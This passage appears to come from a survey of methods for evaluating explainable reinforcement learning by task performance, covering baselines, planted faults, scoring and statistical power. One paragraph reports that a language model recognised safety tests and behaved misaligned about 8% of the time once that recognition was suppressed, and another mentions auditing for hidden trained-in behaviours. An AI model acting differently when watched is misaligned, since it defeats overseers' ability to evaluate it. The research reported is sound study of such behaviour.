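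The effort a task takes can affect whether explanations help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The studies measured overreliance, which is how often people accept the AI's answer when it is wrong. On easy mazes, adding explanations to the AI's answers made no difference. On harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, explanations reduced overreliance. Making explanations easier to check reduced it further, as did paying people more for correct answers. A study that used only the easy mazes would have found no benefit from the explanations.

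Other tasks give the explainer facts that the user lacks, so an explanation can help even an ideal user. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to write directions to a hidden treasure on each of 24 gridworld maps. The writers saw the whole map, while the people who followed the directions saw only the squares around them. Paths were about 7.7 steps shorter with directions than without. The researchers had also ranked the directions as good, medium or bad, using a simulated agent guided by a language model's reading of each message, and participants took shorter paths with the higher-ranked ones. The results show that a task can reveal differences in explanation quality when users need the information. They don't show that XRL methods produce anything as useful, because people wrote these explanations and they describe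 a route.

### Leaving room to improve

Explanations of very different quality would get similar scores on a task that is too easy or too hard. If the agent in the example were right 99% of the time, following it would earn 9.7 points and perfect knowledge would earn 9.92. Even a perfect explanation would add only 0.22 points, a difference that a study of ordinary size would probably miss. A volunteer who cannot write code will fail to repair a training program with or without an explanation.

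Guo and colleagues propose checking whether an explanation could improve people's decisions before testing it on them. They first calculate the gap in score between an ideal user who has all the information about each case and one who knows only the general odds. If this gap is small, the task is unsuitable for testing any explanation. They then collect decisions from people who see no explanation, and calculate how much of the gap remains once an ideal user has made the best use of those decisions, which is how much an explanation could still add. Finally, they run a randomised experiment to measure how much the explanation changes people's actual scores.

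Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier studies of text classification. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They did this poorly without explanations, which left plenty of room for improvement, and heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Random heat maps raised it by 7, so most of the gain may not have come from the information in the maps. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this null result before the study ran.

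Applying the method to a video game would take care because almost every screen is unique. A simple calculation from recorded data would match each screen to its outcome, so the ideal user would appear to have perfect knowledge. Guo and colleagues address this by grouping similar cases and checking the results on held-out data.

The room for improvement depends on the user as well as the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes the value of an AI's signal alone from its value when combined with what the person already knows. Benchmark accuracy reflects the first, but how well a person performs with the AI depends on the second. The experiments in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) support this distinction, since AI models with more information that people lacked produced larger gains over people working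 alone.

Users also need to know the rules of the task. Cautious users who don't know that the agent is right 80% of the time may override every recommendation and earn 2 points. An explanation could then raise their score to 4 merely by getting them to follow the agent, but telling them the 80% figure could do the same. For this reason, Guo and colleagues regard a gain larger than the theoretical maximum as a sign of poor task design.

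This problem is common in the wider literature. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle. They recommend telling participants which actions are available, which states of the world are possible, the prior probability of each state and how scoring works. They also advise simulating an ideal user with and without the signal before running the study, to check that the study could detect the difference.

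When a task is well defined, experimenters can look for where users lose performance. Hullman and colleagues identify four possible causes: starting from the wrong odds, misreading the signal, updating beliefs badly, or choosing a poor action despite accurate beliefs. In the example, a user who thinks the warning is an endorsement has misread the signal, while one who follows a recommendation despite knowing it is probably wrong has chosen a poor action. A clearer display might help the first user but would do little for the second.

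### Ground truth outside the explanation

If experimenters take the correct answer from the explanation, users can score well just by repeating it. For a game or a repair, the ground truth can be the return from the environment. The ground truth is harder to establish when users must say why an agent behaves as it does, because a trained network contains no record of the causes of its behavior. Researchers avoid this problem by building the cause of a behavior into the agent beforehand.

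Experimenters can train several agents on different reward functions, as the Ms. Pac-Man study did, so that they know which goal each agent was meant to pursue. Gyevnar and Towers recommend rewards that do not overlap. But an agent may not learn the intended goal, either because it trains poorly or because it learns to pursue something else that coincided with the reward during training. A user who correctly describes its behaviour will then be marked wrong.

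The other way is to plant a fault, an approach that comes from supervised learning. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on image classifiers with four known defects. To plant a misleading association, they placed every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier then sorted backgrounds with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the association. The other defects were wrong labels on 10% of the training images, accidentally reset weights, and inputs unlike the training data.

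The explanations were heat maps, which highlighted the misleading backgrounds. But maps for mislabelled training images looked much like those from a model trained with correct labels, so they were unlikely to help anyone find the labelling errors.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. Participants saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with two types of heat map and 3 with one. For the model that relied on backgrounds, it was 2 with two types and 3 with one. Some participants still recommended that model, although most said the maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected.

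Participants firmly rejected the models with the other three defects, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They could see these errors without the heat maps, so these parts of the study tested the explanations only weakly. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on the dog-breed task and that people with no knowledge of the subject might behave differently.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two further problems with planted faults. The choice of faults is crucial to the results, yet according to the paper, researchers had not thoroughly studied how to plant them. And when a method explains one case at a time, its usefulness depends on which cases people examine, so even a good heat map won't help if nobody looks at an image that reveals the fault.

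*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations have often helped people confirm a misleading signal they already suspected, but seem to work poorly when the signal is unexpected. A test that gives users a list of possible faults could therefore overstate how useful an explanation would be to a developer who has no such list.

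Rachum and colleagues use planted faults in reinforcement learning, making small changes to the training code or the environment. Such a change may not produce a faulty agent, because training may compensate for it. Experimenters therefore need to check that the agent performs worse and that undoing the change restores its performance. Adebayo and colleagues made a similar check when they tested their classifier on empty backgrounds.

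### Output formats and new cases

A task can favour an explanation because the explanation's format resembles the required answer. For example, if users must choose an agent's goal from written descriptions, a method that produces text about rewards has an advantage over one that produces video.

Outcome scores don't require users to put their understanding into any particular form, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Zhou and colleagues found that participants took about 25 steps on average when the directions included actions such as "go up twice", and about 34 when the directions did not. The directions also differed in other ways, so their general quality may explain part of the difference. Still, explanations that give users steps to follow will tend to do better on a test scored by path length. Researchers who want to compare methods broadly need several tasks that call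 for different kinds of information.

Test cases should be new to the user, because someone who has already played a level may know where the danger is without reading the explanation. The treasure experiment used 24 maps in 12 pairs, with only small differences between the two maps in each pair. Pairs like these could help experimenters catch users who repeat an old route. When the user is a language model, the answer may also be in its training data or online, so Rachum and colleagues plan to cut off the model's internet access. Test cases should also be new to the researchers who develop the explanations, because a method tuned on a particular set of faults may do well only on those faults.

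### Does a task measure only one use?

Critics of task-grounded evaluation often object that a task measures only one use of an explanation. Rachum and colleagues call their repair measure partial. They focus on developers and do not address end users' trust or regulators' demand for accountability.

The objection applies even within a single kind of task, because which explanation is better can depend on how many points a mistake loses. Compare the warning in the example with a second one that appears in half of the cases where the agent is wrong and never when it is right. If a wrong recommendation loses the user 20 points, the first warning gives the higher average payoff, 6.66 against 6.2, but if it loses only 5 points, the second does, with 7.7 against 7.41. The first warning catches more errors but sometimes makes the user reject good advice.

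Guo and colleagues offer a partial answer based on the Blackwell order. One source of information ranks above another if an ideal user would do at least as well with it in every decision problem. Researchers cannot test every problem, but when the state has only two values, such as whether the agent is right or wrong, they can test a family of simple scoring rules instead. Each rule sets a different threshold of belief at which the user should switch from one action to the other. If one explanation is at least as good at every threshold, its advantage does not depend on the experimenters' choice of payoffs. Neither warning in the example is at least as good as the other at every threshold. The order also assumes ideal users, so it cannot show which explanation real people will understand.

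The score in a task-grounded evaluation reflects whether a user's trust is justified, so trust is less of a problem than it may seem. In the example, a user who follows every recommendation earns 4 points, one who rejects them all earns 2, and one who trusts the agent only when it is right earns 8.4. The score would still be a poor guide to repairing the agent, because a user can know when it fails without knowing how to fix it.

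Explanations meant to provide accountability are harder to score by task performance. According to Guo and colleagues, any use of an explanation can become a decision task if there is a true state of the world and the user is uncertain about it. Determining whether an agent broke a particular rule meets this requirement, and experimenters could plant violations to test whether explanations help auditors find them. But a person denied a loan by an automated system may be owed the reasons even if they can't act on them. The explanation would then need to be true and understandable, so tests of fidelity and comprehension would be more relevant than a task score.

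## What should an explanation be compared with?

If developers repair 60% of faulty agents when given an explanation, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the explanation helped. They might have repaired 40% without it, or 70%. The conclusion depends on what the comparison group was given, which has varied widely across XRL experiments.

### What each comparison isolates

Take again the agent whose recommendations are right 80% of the time, with its original payoffs, including 2 points for overriding it. Suppose experimenters give seven groups of users different kinds of help and get these invented results:

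| What the users have | Average points per decision |
|---|---|
| No advice and no explanation | 2.0 |
| Advice without reasons | 4.2 |
| Advice and a placebo explanation | 3.5 |
| Advice and raw video of the agent | 4.8 |
| Advice and a rival explanation | 3.0 |
| Advice and the new explanation | 3.7 |
| Advice and the truth about whether it is right (oracle) | 8.2 |

Adding the new explanation lowered users' scores. Users who had only the agent's advice scored 0.5 points more than users who also had the explanation. The researchers could still truthfully report that users with the new explanation scored 0.7 points more than users with the rival explanation, and 1.7 points more than users without the agent.

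Only the no-explanation baseline shows this. It removes the explanation but keeps the task, the information and the tools the same, so the difference in score is the explanation's lift, here −0.5. When the task is to act on advice, the baseline has to include the advice, because a comparison with people working alone measures the combined effect of the advice and the reasons for it. The same problem can arise when users play a game themselves and the explanation contains a hidden recommendation, such as "go left, because there is a pit on the right". Comparing them with a group that hears only "go left" shows how much the reason adds.

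A placebo explanation looks like the real one and is just as long, but contains no useful information about the agent. Comparing the two separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having something to look at, which may make people concentrate harder, trust the agent more or lose time. In the table, users score 0.7 points lower with the placebo than with bare advice, and 0.2 points higher with the new explanation than with the placebo. The content is therefore slightly useful, and the researchers should work on the presentation. A placebo can also show that an explanation's apparent success did not come from its content, as the random heat maps did in the hotel-review study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

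Good placebos are hard to make. Marks (2025), in *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability Progress*, recalls a 2018 experiment in which saliency maps from an image classifier with random weights looked as convincing as those from a trained one. The maps seemed to pick out edges. In a video game, such a map would probably still highlight ghosts and pills, which could help a newcomer. Experimenters could instead show a genuine explanation of a different agent, but this may mislead people if the two agents behave differently. If it does, beating the placebo shows only that the tested explanation is better than false information.

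Comparing an explanation with raw video of the agent shows what the explanation adds to watching alone. Many XRL methods show some of the agent's behaviour, and users can learn from that behaviour without the rest of the explanation. The video and the explanation have to be the same length because people who watch for longer see more situations. In the table, people who watched the video scored 1.1 points higher than people given the new explanation. The Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues had no raw video control.

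Comparing an explanation with a rival method can help someone choose which one to provide, but not decide whether to provide one at all. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people used both a new summary of how a team of agents coordinates and a baseline that showed a separate graph for each agent. They answered questions about coordination better with the new summary. Because both conditions included a summary, the study doesn't show whether either was better than watching the team at work.

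In an oracle condition, users are given the relevant fact directly. The oracle group in the table scores 4 points more than the group with bare advice, so the task left plenty of room for improvement, and the explanation must have failed for another reason. If the oracle group had also scored 4.2, it would have meant that users couldn't benefit even from knowing the fact. The oracle group's gain estimates the most an explanation could add, though a good explanation might add more by putting the fact in a more usable form. The planned EvalXRL benchmark includes both an oracle and a no-explanation baseline.

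An experiment that includes both a no-explanation group and rival explanations can test whether an explanation helps at all and whether it helps more than the alternatives. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked 81 people to predict which way an agent would walk round some coloured shapes to reach a green square. Some shapes were dangerous, and participants had to work out which. The experimenters assigned the dangers after each person's first guess so that everyone started out wrong. One group then read sentences such as a warning that the lower route passed near dangerous blue obstacles. A second group saw a heat map of the values the agent had learned, a third saw the average Q-value of each route, and the last saw only the correct answer.

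About 86% of people given the sentences got both later predictions right, compared with 67% given Q-values, 63% given heat maps and 55% given no explanation. The sentences were significantly better than no explanation (p < 0.05), but not significantly better than Q-values or heat maps. With about 20 people in each group, the 19-point gap between the sentences and Q-values is about four people. The experiment supports the claim that the sentences help people predict what the agent will do, but it remains uncertain whether they help more than Q-values or heat maps.

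### Head-to-head experiments from 2021 to 2023

Three well-known experiments compared XRL methods directly, and all of them used footage of the agent as the baseline. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested different ways of choosing which moments of play to show, each both with and without a saliency map. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One learned from the ordinary game score, another received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

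Huber and colleagues split the 133 participants into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups watched clips that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV algorithm had chosen for their importance and variety. The other two watched clips sampled at random from the agent's play, which the researchers call likelihood-based summaries because common situations are more likely to appear. One group of each pair also saw saliency maps. Every summary contained five moments with ten steps of play before and after each, so all groups saw the same amount of footage. The researchers made ten random summaries and spread them among participants, in case one was unusually good or bad.

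Participants tried to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at picking the objects than people who saw random clips. Without saliency maps, they were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference, although written descriptions tended to be better when the maps accompanied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and agent choices tended to be better when they accompanied random clips. Most people did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. Huber and colleagues suspect that the maps were hard to follow in moving video.

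In a 2022 follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward-decomposition bars. They again compared HIGHLIGHTS with random sampling, each with and without the local explanation. They ran the experiment in Ms. Pac-Man, with 159 people after exclusions, and in a motorway driving game, with 127. For each pair of rewards, such as speeding up and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

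The bars improved accuracy in both games. In Ms. Pac-Man, each group with bars did significantly better than each group without them (p < 0.001). The differences in the driving game were also significant (p between 0.014 and 0.018). Without the bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random ones in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in the driving game. With the bars, the way the moments were chosen made no significant overall difference.

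Septon and colleagues argue that combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS still helped when an agent's preferences were close. Their example is a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged this agent correctly 55% of the time with bars on HIGHLIGHTS moments and 44% with bars on random ones, but the 95% confidence intervals (41% to 69% and 34% to 54%) overlap too much to establish an advantage. The groups that saw only videos scored 26% with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random clips, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three possible answers.

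The groups with bars saw still images, while the others saw videos, so the groups differed in format as well as explanation. A still image shows less of the agent's behaviour, which should have put the bars at a disadvantage, but it may also be easier to study. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. The bars showed the value the agent placed on each reward, and participants had to say which reward it valued more.

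In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) compared the bars with their own method, COViz. COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action in some state, lets it follow its policy for seven more steps, and plays the resulting path alongside the one the agent would have taken. The researchers chose states where the two paths ended in situations that the agent valued very differently. Participants again judged the preferences of agents in the driving game. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation or only the summary clips. In the second, 49 people saw all three types.

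| What participants saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction, first study (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary clips only | 31% | not tested | 5.40 |
| COViz | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than either method alone in both studies (p < 0.001), and better than the clips in the first (p = 0.002). The two methods did not differ significantly. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and the people with only the clips gave the highest average rating although their accuracy was the lowest. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, and 26 ranked the combination last.

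These experiments make a good case for testing explanations together, but participants who got the combination also had more material than anyone else. Amitai and colleagues reply that extra information did not always help in earlier research. A stricter test would give the other groups the same amount to look at, for example by adding a placebo video to the bars. In the second study, participants also always saw the combination last, when they had the most practice. The first study avoided that problem and found almost the same scores.

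Identifying an agent's preferences is a prediction test, so most of these results concern understanding, not task completion. Choosing an agent to play on one's behalf is closer to completing a task, and better understanding doesn't always improve that choice. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), counterfactual images helped people understand the agents' strategies but did not help them choose suitable agents for particular tasks. As of 2026, Rachum and colleagues knew of no experiment that compared XRL methods with each other on a controlled set of faults.

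### What has to be equal

A comparison is fair if the groups differ only in the explanation. Access to the agent is the hardest condition to equalise, because explanation methods have different requirements for the agent. *GANterfactual-RL* points out that researchers must design the agent and its reward function specifically for reward decomposition. A developer whose agent learned from a single reward total would have to retrain it to use this method, while a saliency map that works by altering the input can be added to an existing agent. An experiment that runs both methods on a specially trained agent can fairly compare their usefulness, but it doesn't show that only reward decomposition required the special training.

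The compared explanations should also cover the same states. If each method chooses its own, the experiment measures the combined effect of the choice and the explanation. Huber and colleagues observe that studies of local explanations choose which states to show, often without discussing it, and that this choice may strongly affect what people understand. Amitai and colleagues repeated their experiment with states sampled by how often the agent met them. All the explanations were useful on informative states and did not differ significantly, but on less informative states every explanation except the combination did worse than a coin toss.

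The time limit should include the time spent reading the explanation. If everyone gets ten minutes for a repair, but one group gets five more to study a saliency map, that group's advantage may come from the extra time to think. If everyone gets fifteen minutes in total, reading the explanation leaves less time for the repair, as it would at work.

Practice and instructions are, in principle, easier to match across groups. Huber and colleagues had everyone play Ms. Pac-Man and pass a quiz on the rules before seeing any agents. The groups shown saliency maps also had to pass a quiz about the maps. People need this training to use an unfamiliar display, but it gives them another chance to think about how the agent works. People given a placebo explanation could do equivalent training. Every group should get the same facts about the task, such as how often the agent is right.

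The number of queries matters when users can question the agent repeatedly. Someone who requests twenty counterfactuals can form a hypothesis, test it and revise it, which a single printed explanation doesn't allow. Rachum and colleagues plan to let users call an XRL method several times within a fixed budget, and suggest reducing the budget to one call to measure how much repeated use contributes. The baseline group needs an equivalent budget of test runs. Otherwise, users with the XRL method may do better because of the extra simulations and not because of the explanations.

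Interface quality is harder to equalise than the number of queries. In EvalXRL, each method will come with a bundle of documentation, papers, code and examples. Rachum and colleagues concede that two competent bundles for the same method could produce different repair scores, so a score reflects both the method and its bundle. They intend to publish the bundles and let the inventors of each method submit the version they prefer. They also propose testing a rich and a minimal bundle for each method. If scores differed as much between two bundles for one method as between two methods, a ranking would mostly reflect the quality of the documentation.

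### Beating the best alternative

Even under equal conditions, researchers must decide which alternative a method should have to beat. Marks argues that they should show their methods beating approaches that do not use interpretability, on a task whose goal does not mention interpretability. Making a language model more honest is such a task, but finding the circuit inside it that produces some behaviour is not, because only interpretability could achieve that goal. He worries that the field's apparent insights may be illusions, as with the saliency maps of the untrained network, and that its true insights may be too minor to matter. Success on a practical task is evidence against both possibilities.

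Marks wants researchers to compare methods in what he calls a "fair fight". They specify what each approach has access to, and the interpretability method must beat the best alternative with the same access. For example, if a method uses a model's internals and some data about honesty to make the model more honest, researchers would compare it with instructing the model to be honest, putting examples from the data in its prompt, and training it further on the data.

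Marks's own work shows how easily researchers can miss the best alternative. He and his colleagues developed SHIFT, a method for predicting people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, even though gender and profession were correlated in the labelled data. SHIFT finds the parts of a language model that seem related to gender and switches them off. They compared it with the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier worked about as well. He accepts that deleting words would fail on other tasks, but says SHIFT might fail on them too, and that someone would need to demonstrate otherwise.

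A fair fight is less demanding than what Marks calls "no holds barred", where competitors may also change the conditions, for instance by collecting new data in which gender and profession are not correlated. He expects SHIFT would lose that contest, but he considers a fair fight enough to validate an insight, even on a toy problem.

On Treasure Grid, the best alternative could be very simple. A developer with the training code can look up the discount factor and see that it is 0.3, which is faster than finding the same fault by studying an explanation for ten minutes. A developer without the code can instead run the agent once on a board chosen to distinguish this fault from clipped rewards. Suppose a small treasure is one move away and a large one is two moves away. The agent with a discount of 0.3 values the large treasure at 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the small one at 1, so it goes for the large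 one. The agent with clipped rewards gets the same reward for either treasure, so it takes the small one because it is closer.

*Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, a sequel to Marks's essay, makes the related argument that standard machine learning handles a problem better when people can readily detect it from behaviour. By that reasoning, XRL methods are most useful when people cannot tell what is wrong from ordinary runs.

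In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend trying simple methods before complicated ones, an approach they call minimalism. To study a language model, researchers would first prompt it or read its written reasoning, and would design something new only after such methods had failed. The advice follows disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately the features reconstructed that activity. They had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved largely wrong when they turned to practical tasks. They still found the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

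They also describe a case in which a simple method did at least as well as a more complex one. Anthropic's safety tests of its language model Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity associated with it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. In XRL, the equivalent starting points would be raw video, a log of rewards and a few hand-made test boards.

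*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach combines two standards, one for understanding and one for improving some practical measure. A method may reveal something real about a network without beating a simple baseline, and applying both standards together may lead researchers to neglect understanding. Google DeepMind replies in part that a practical task can itself test understanding, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The objection is a good reason not to abandon a method after it loses one comparison, but it does not help a developer choose between the method and a way of repairing an agent that takes fewer resources.

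### Results from language-model research

Researchers who included strong baselines in tests on language models have often found that explanations helped little. In *ALMANACS* (2023), Mills and colleagues gave one language model explanations of another and had it predict the other's behaviour. Rachum and colleagues report that no explanation method did better than giving no explanation.

Two benchmarks from 2026 concern auditing, in which an investigator tries to uncover something that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that scored well in isolation often failed to help an AI agent investigate. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues compared methods that examine a model's internals with simply prompting the model, on an equal budget, and found that most of the methods did no better than prompting.

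The arguments for a strong baseline and for *Pando*'s equal budgets apply directly to XRL. It would be unfair to compare a method that runs thousands of simulations with a developer who is allowed only ten.

The negative results apply less well to reinforcement learning agents. They concern language models and mostly different explanation methods. AI systems also took the user's role, and *ALMANACS* tests prediction rather than task completion. In some XRL experiments, people given explanations understood agents better than a baseline group did, for example when COViz was combined with reward decomposition. Prompting also has no direct counterpart for an agent that only outputs moves in a game, because users can't ask it what it is trying to do. The closest equivalent is to let users put the agent in situations they choose and watch what it does, with as much computation as the explanation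 method uses.

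## How is task completion scored, and when is a difference real?

The simplest measure of task completion is raw reward, such as the return of a repaired agent or the points a person and an agent earn together. Gyevnar and Towers note that raw reward is generally easy to measure, but users can sometimes earn it without an explanation. It also has no common scale, so researchers can't sensibly average it over different tasks. A gain of 3 points is large on a board where the best treasure is worth 10, but tiny in a game scored in thousands.

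Success rate is the share of users who reach a set standard, such as restoring 90% of an agent's original return. It is easy to understand and works for any task, but it treats a near miss like a total failure. Rachum and colleagues avoid this by scoring the repaired agent on a continuous scale, without asking whether the developer found the bug.

Gyevnar and Towers warn that time taken may not reflect how effective an explanation is. A developer who gives up after two minutes records a shorter time than one who finds the fault after ten. Comparing only the people who succeed doesn't fully solve this, because an explanation that helps weaker developers succeed will look worse when their slow times are included. Giving everyone the same time limit and scoring what they achieve avoids the problem.

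Improvement per session is the slope of a straight line fitted to a user's scores. A user who scores 90, 100, 110 and 120 points in four sessions improves by 10 points per session, while one who scores 120 every time does not improve, despite doing at least as well in every session. A slope can show that explanations speed up learning, but readers also need the scores to see who performed better.

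### Normalised score and lift

A normalised score puts different tasks on one scale. For a repair task, Rachum and colleagues use this formula:

score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P_post is the agent's performance after the repair, P_broken is its performance with the fault, and P_clean is the performance of an agent that never had the fault. A score of 0 means the repair did not change performance, and a score of 1 means it fully restored performance. Lift is the score with an explanation minus the score without one on the same fault.

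Suppose the healthy agent earns an average return of 8 and the faulty one earns 2. Developers without an explanation bring it up to 5. Those with method A reach 6.5, and those with method B end up at 1:

| | Return after repair | Score | Lift | Score clipped at 0 | Lift after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 | 0.50 | | 0.50 | |
| Method A | 6.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
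| Method B | 1 | −0.17 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.50 |

Clipping replaces any score below 0 with 0 and any score above 1 with 1. It changes B's lift from −0.67 to −0.50, the lift B would have if its users had left the agent alone, even though they made the agent worse. Rachum and colleagues plan to clip their main score but also report the unclipped one, because clipped scores don't distinguish harm from no effect.

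Clipping can also make a useless method look helpful. If one developer lowers the agent's return from 2 to 1 and another raises it from 2 to 3, their unclipped scores average 0. Clipping raises the first score to 0 and leaves the second at 0.17, so the average becomes 0.08.

The score becomes unstable when P_clean is close to P_broken. If a mild fault lowers the return only from 8 to 7.5, a one-point difference between two groups of developers becomes a lift of 2. Both reference values are also estimates, and small measurement errors might put them at 7.8 and 7.7, which would turn the same one-point difference into a lift of 10. If the errors put P_clean below P_broken, every score would change sign. Experimenters can prevent this by choosing faults that lower the return substantially and measuring both reference values over many runs. They can also publish the raw returns so that readers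 can check the scores.

### Different people or the same people twice

In a between-subjects design, each user works under one condition, and experimenters compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but some users are much better at the task than others, and this variation can hide the effect of an explanation. In a within-subjects design, each user works under every condition, so experimenters can compare the same user's performance across conditions.

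Researchers usually express the size of a difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A study's power is the chance that it finds a significant difference if there is a real one of the assumed size. In *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, Brysbaert (2019) calculates that detecting d = 0.4 with 80% power takes two groups of 100 people between subjects (each person is tested in one condition) or 52 people within subjects (each person is tested in both).

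The saving depends on r, the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. The effect size that matters within subjects is:

d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

Brysbaert's figure of 52 people corresponds to r = 0.5, where d_z equals d. If r were 0.8, d_z would be 0.63 and about 22 people would be enough. If r were 0, the study would need about 100 people, which is still half the total needed for two separate groups.

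In within-subjects designs, the order of the conditions can affect the scores, because people get better with practice or worse as they tire. Experimenters can balance this by giving different people different orders, but the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of conditions. The behavioural experiment in *Anterograde interference emerges along a gradient as a function of task similarity* had four conditions, so it took 24 people to use every order once.

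Balancing the order doesn't help much when people learn something lasting from an explanation. A developer whose first explanation reveals a wrong discount factor will probably check the discount factor next time even without an explanation, which makes the baseline look better than it should. Using different problems in each condition reduces this carry-over, as in the MicroRTS-Lite study by Zhang and colleagues, where each expert answered different questions with and without the causal graph. Experimenters can also check for carry-over by comparing only the first condition that each person completed. If they expect a lot of it, using a separate group for each condition is safer.

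### Repeated answers and repeated training

Several answers from one person are worth less than the same number of answers from different people. In the Ms. Pac-Man goal study, someone who misunderstood saliency maps would probably get all four questions about them wrong, so the 400 answers contain less information than 400 separate people would provide. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ and each person gives m answers, the effective number of answers is:

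n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the 400 answers carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. A comparison of separate groups that treats all 400 as independent will produce p-values that are too small.

The simplest solution is to average each person's answers and compare the averages. Mixed-effects models use the individual answers but estimate a separate baseline for each person. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people interpret AI explanations, uses a mixed-effects model to analyse accuracy.

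Reinforcement learning adds its own variation because training depends on random events, so the same repaired code can produce a good agent in one training run and a poor one in the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured this variation by running five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drawing smaller sets of runs at random to imitate published studies, most of which had used three or five runs. The median scores varied so much that one algorithm, DER, may be better than another, OTR, although the published figures suggested the opposite. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20% in median score.

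A task-grounded evaluation therefore needs several training runs for each repair. Fixing the random seed is not a substitute, because a particular seed may favour one repair over another. Training ten agents from one developer's code helps measure how good that repair is, but the ten runs still count as one user.

Every group should also use the same rule for choosing which run to report. Agarwal and colleagues found that the algorithm CURL had seemed better than DER because CURL's published scores were maximums, while DER's were not. DER scored much higher than CURL when both were scored by CURL's rule. A developer who submits the best of ten retrained agents would have the same advantage over one who submits the first.

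### How many users a study needs

For two separate groups, the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the number of users per group is approximately:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The exact calculation for a t-test gives 64 users per group for d = 0.5 and 394 for d = 0.2. If returns in the repair example have a standard deviation of 3 across developers, Method A's gain of 1.5 points is d = 0.5, so the study needs 128 developers in total. A gain of 0.6 points would need 788. Comparing success rates also takes many users, with about 97 per group needed to detect a rise from 40% to 60%.

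Many XRL studies are smaller than this. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compared 33 people in a control group with 37 who received explanations, which gives 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.68 or more. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), Fernandes and Sardinha calculated that with 38 participants they could reliably detect an effect of explanations on performance only if d was at least 0.86. Brysbaert suggests planning for d = 0.4 when there is no better information, because large replication projects in psychology have found effects of about that size on average.

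Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. If method A's true gain is 1.5 points, a study with 20 developers per group would find a significant gain only about a third of the time. A gain that is significant in a study of that size must be at least 1.9 points, so every significant result in A's favour would overstate its benefit. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will get an inflated estimate and may plan the next study around it. Brysbaert considers small pilot studies almost worthless for estimating effect sizes, for much the same reason.

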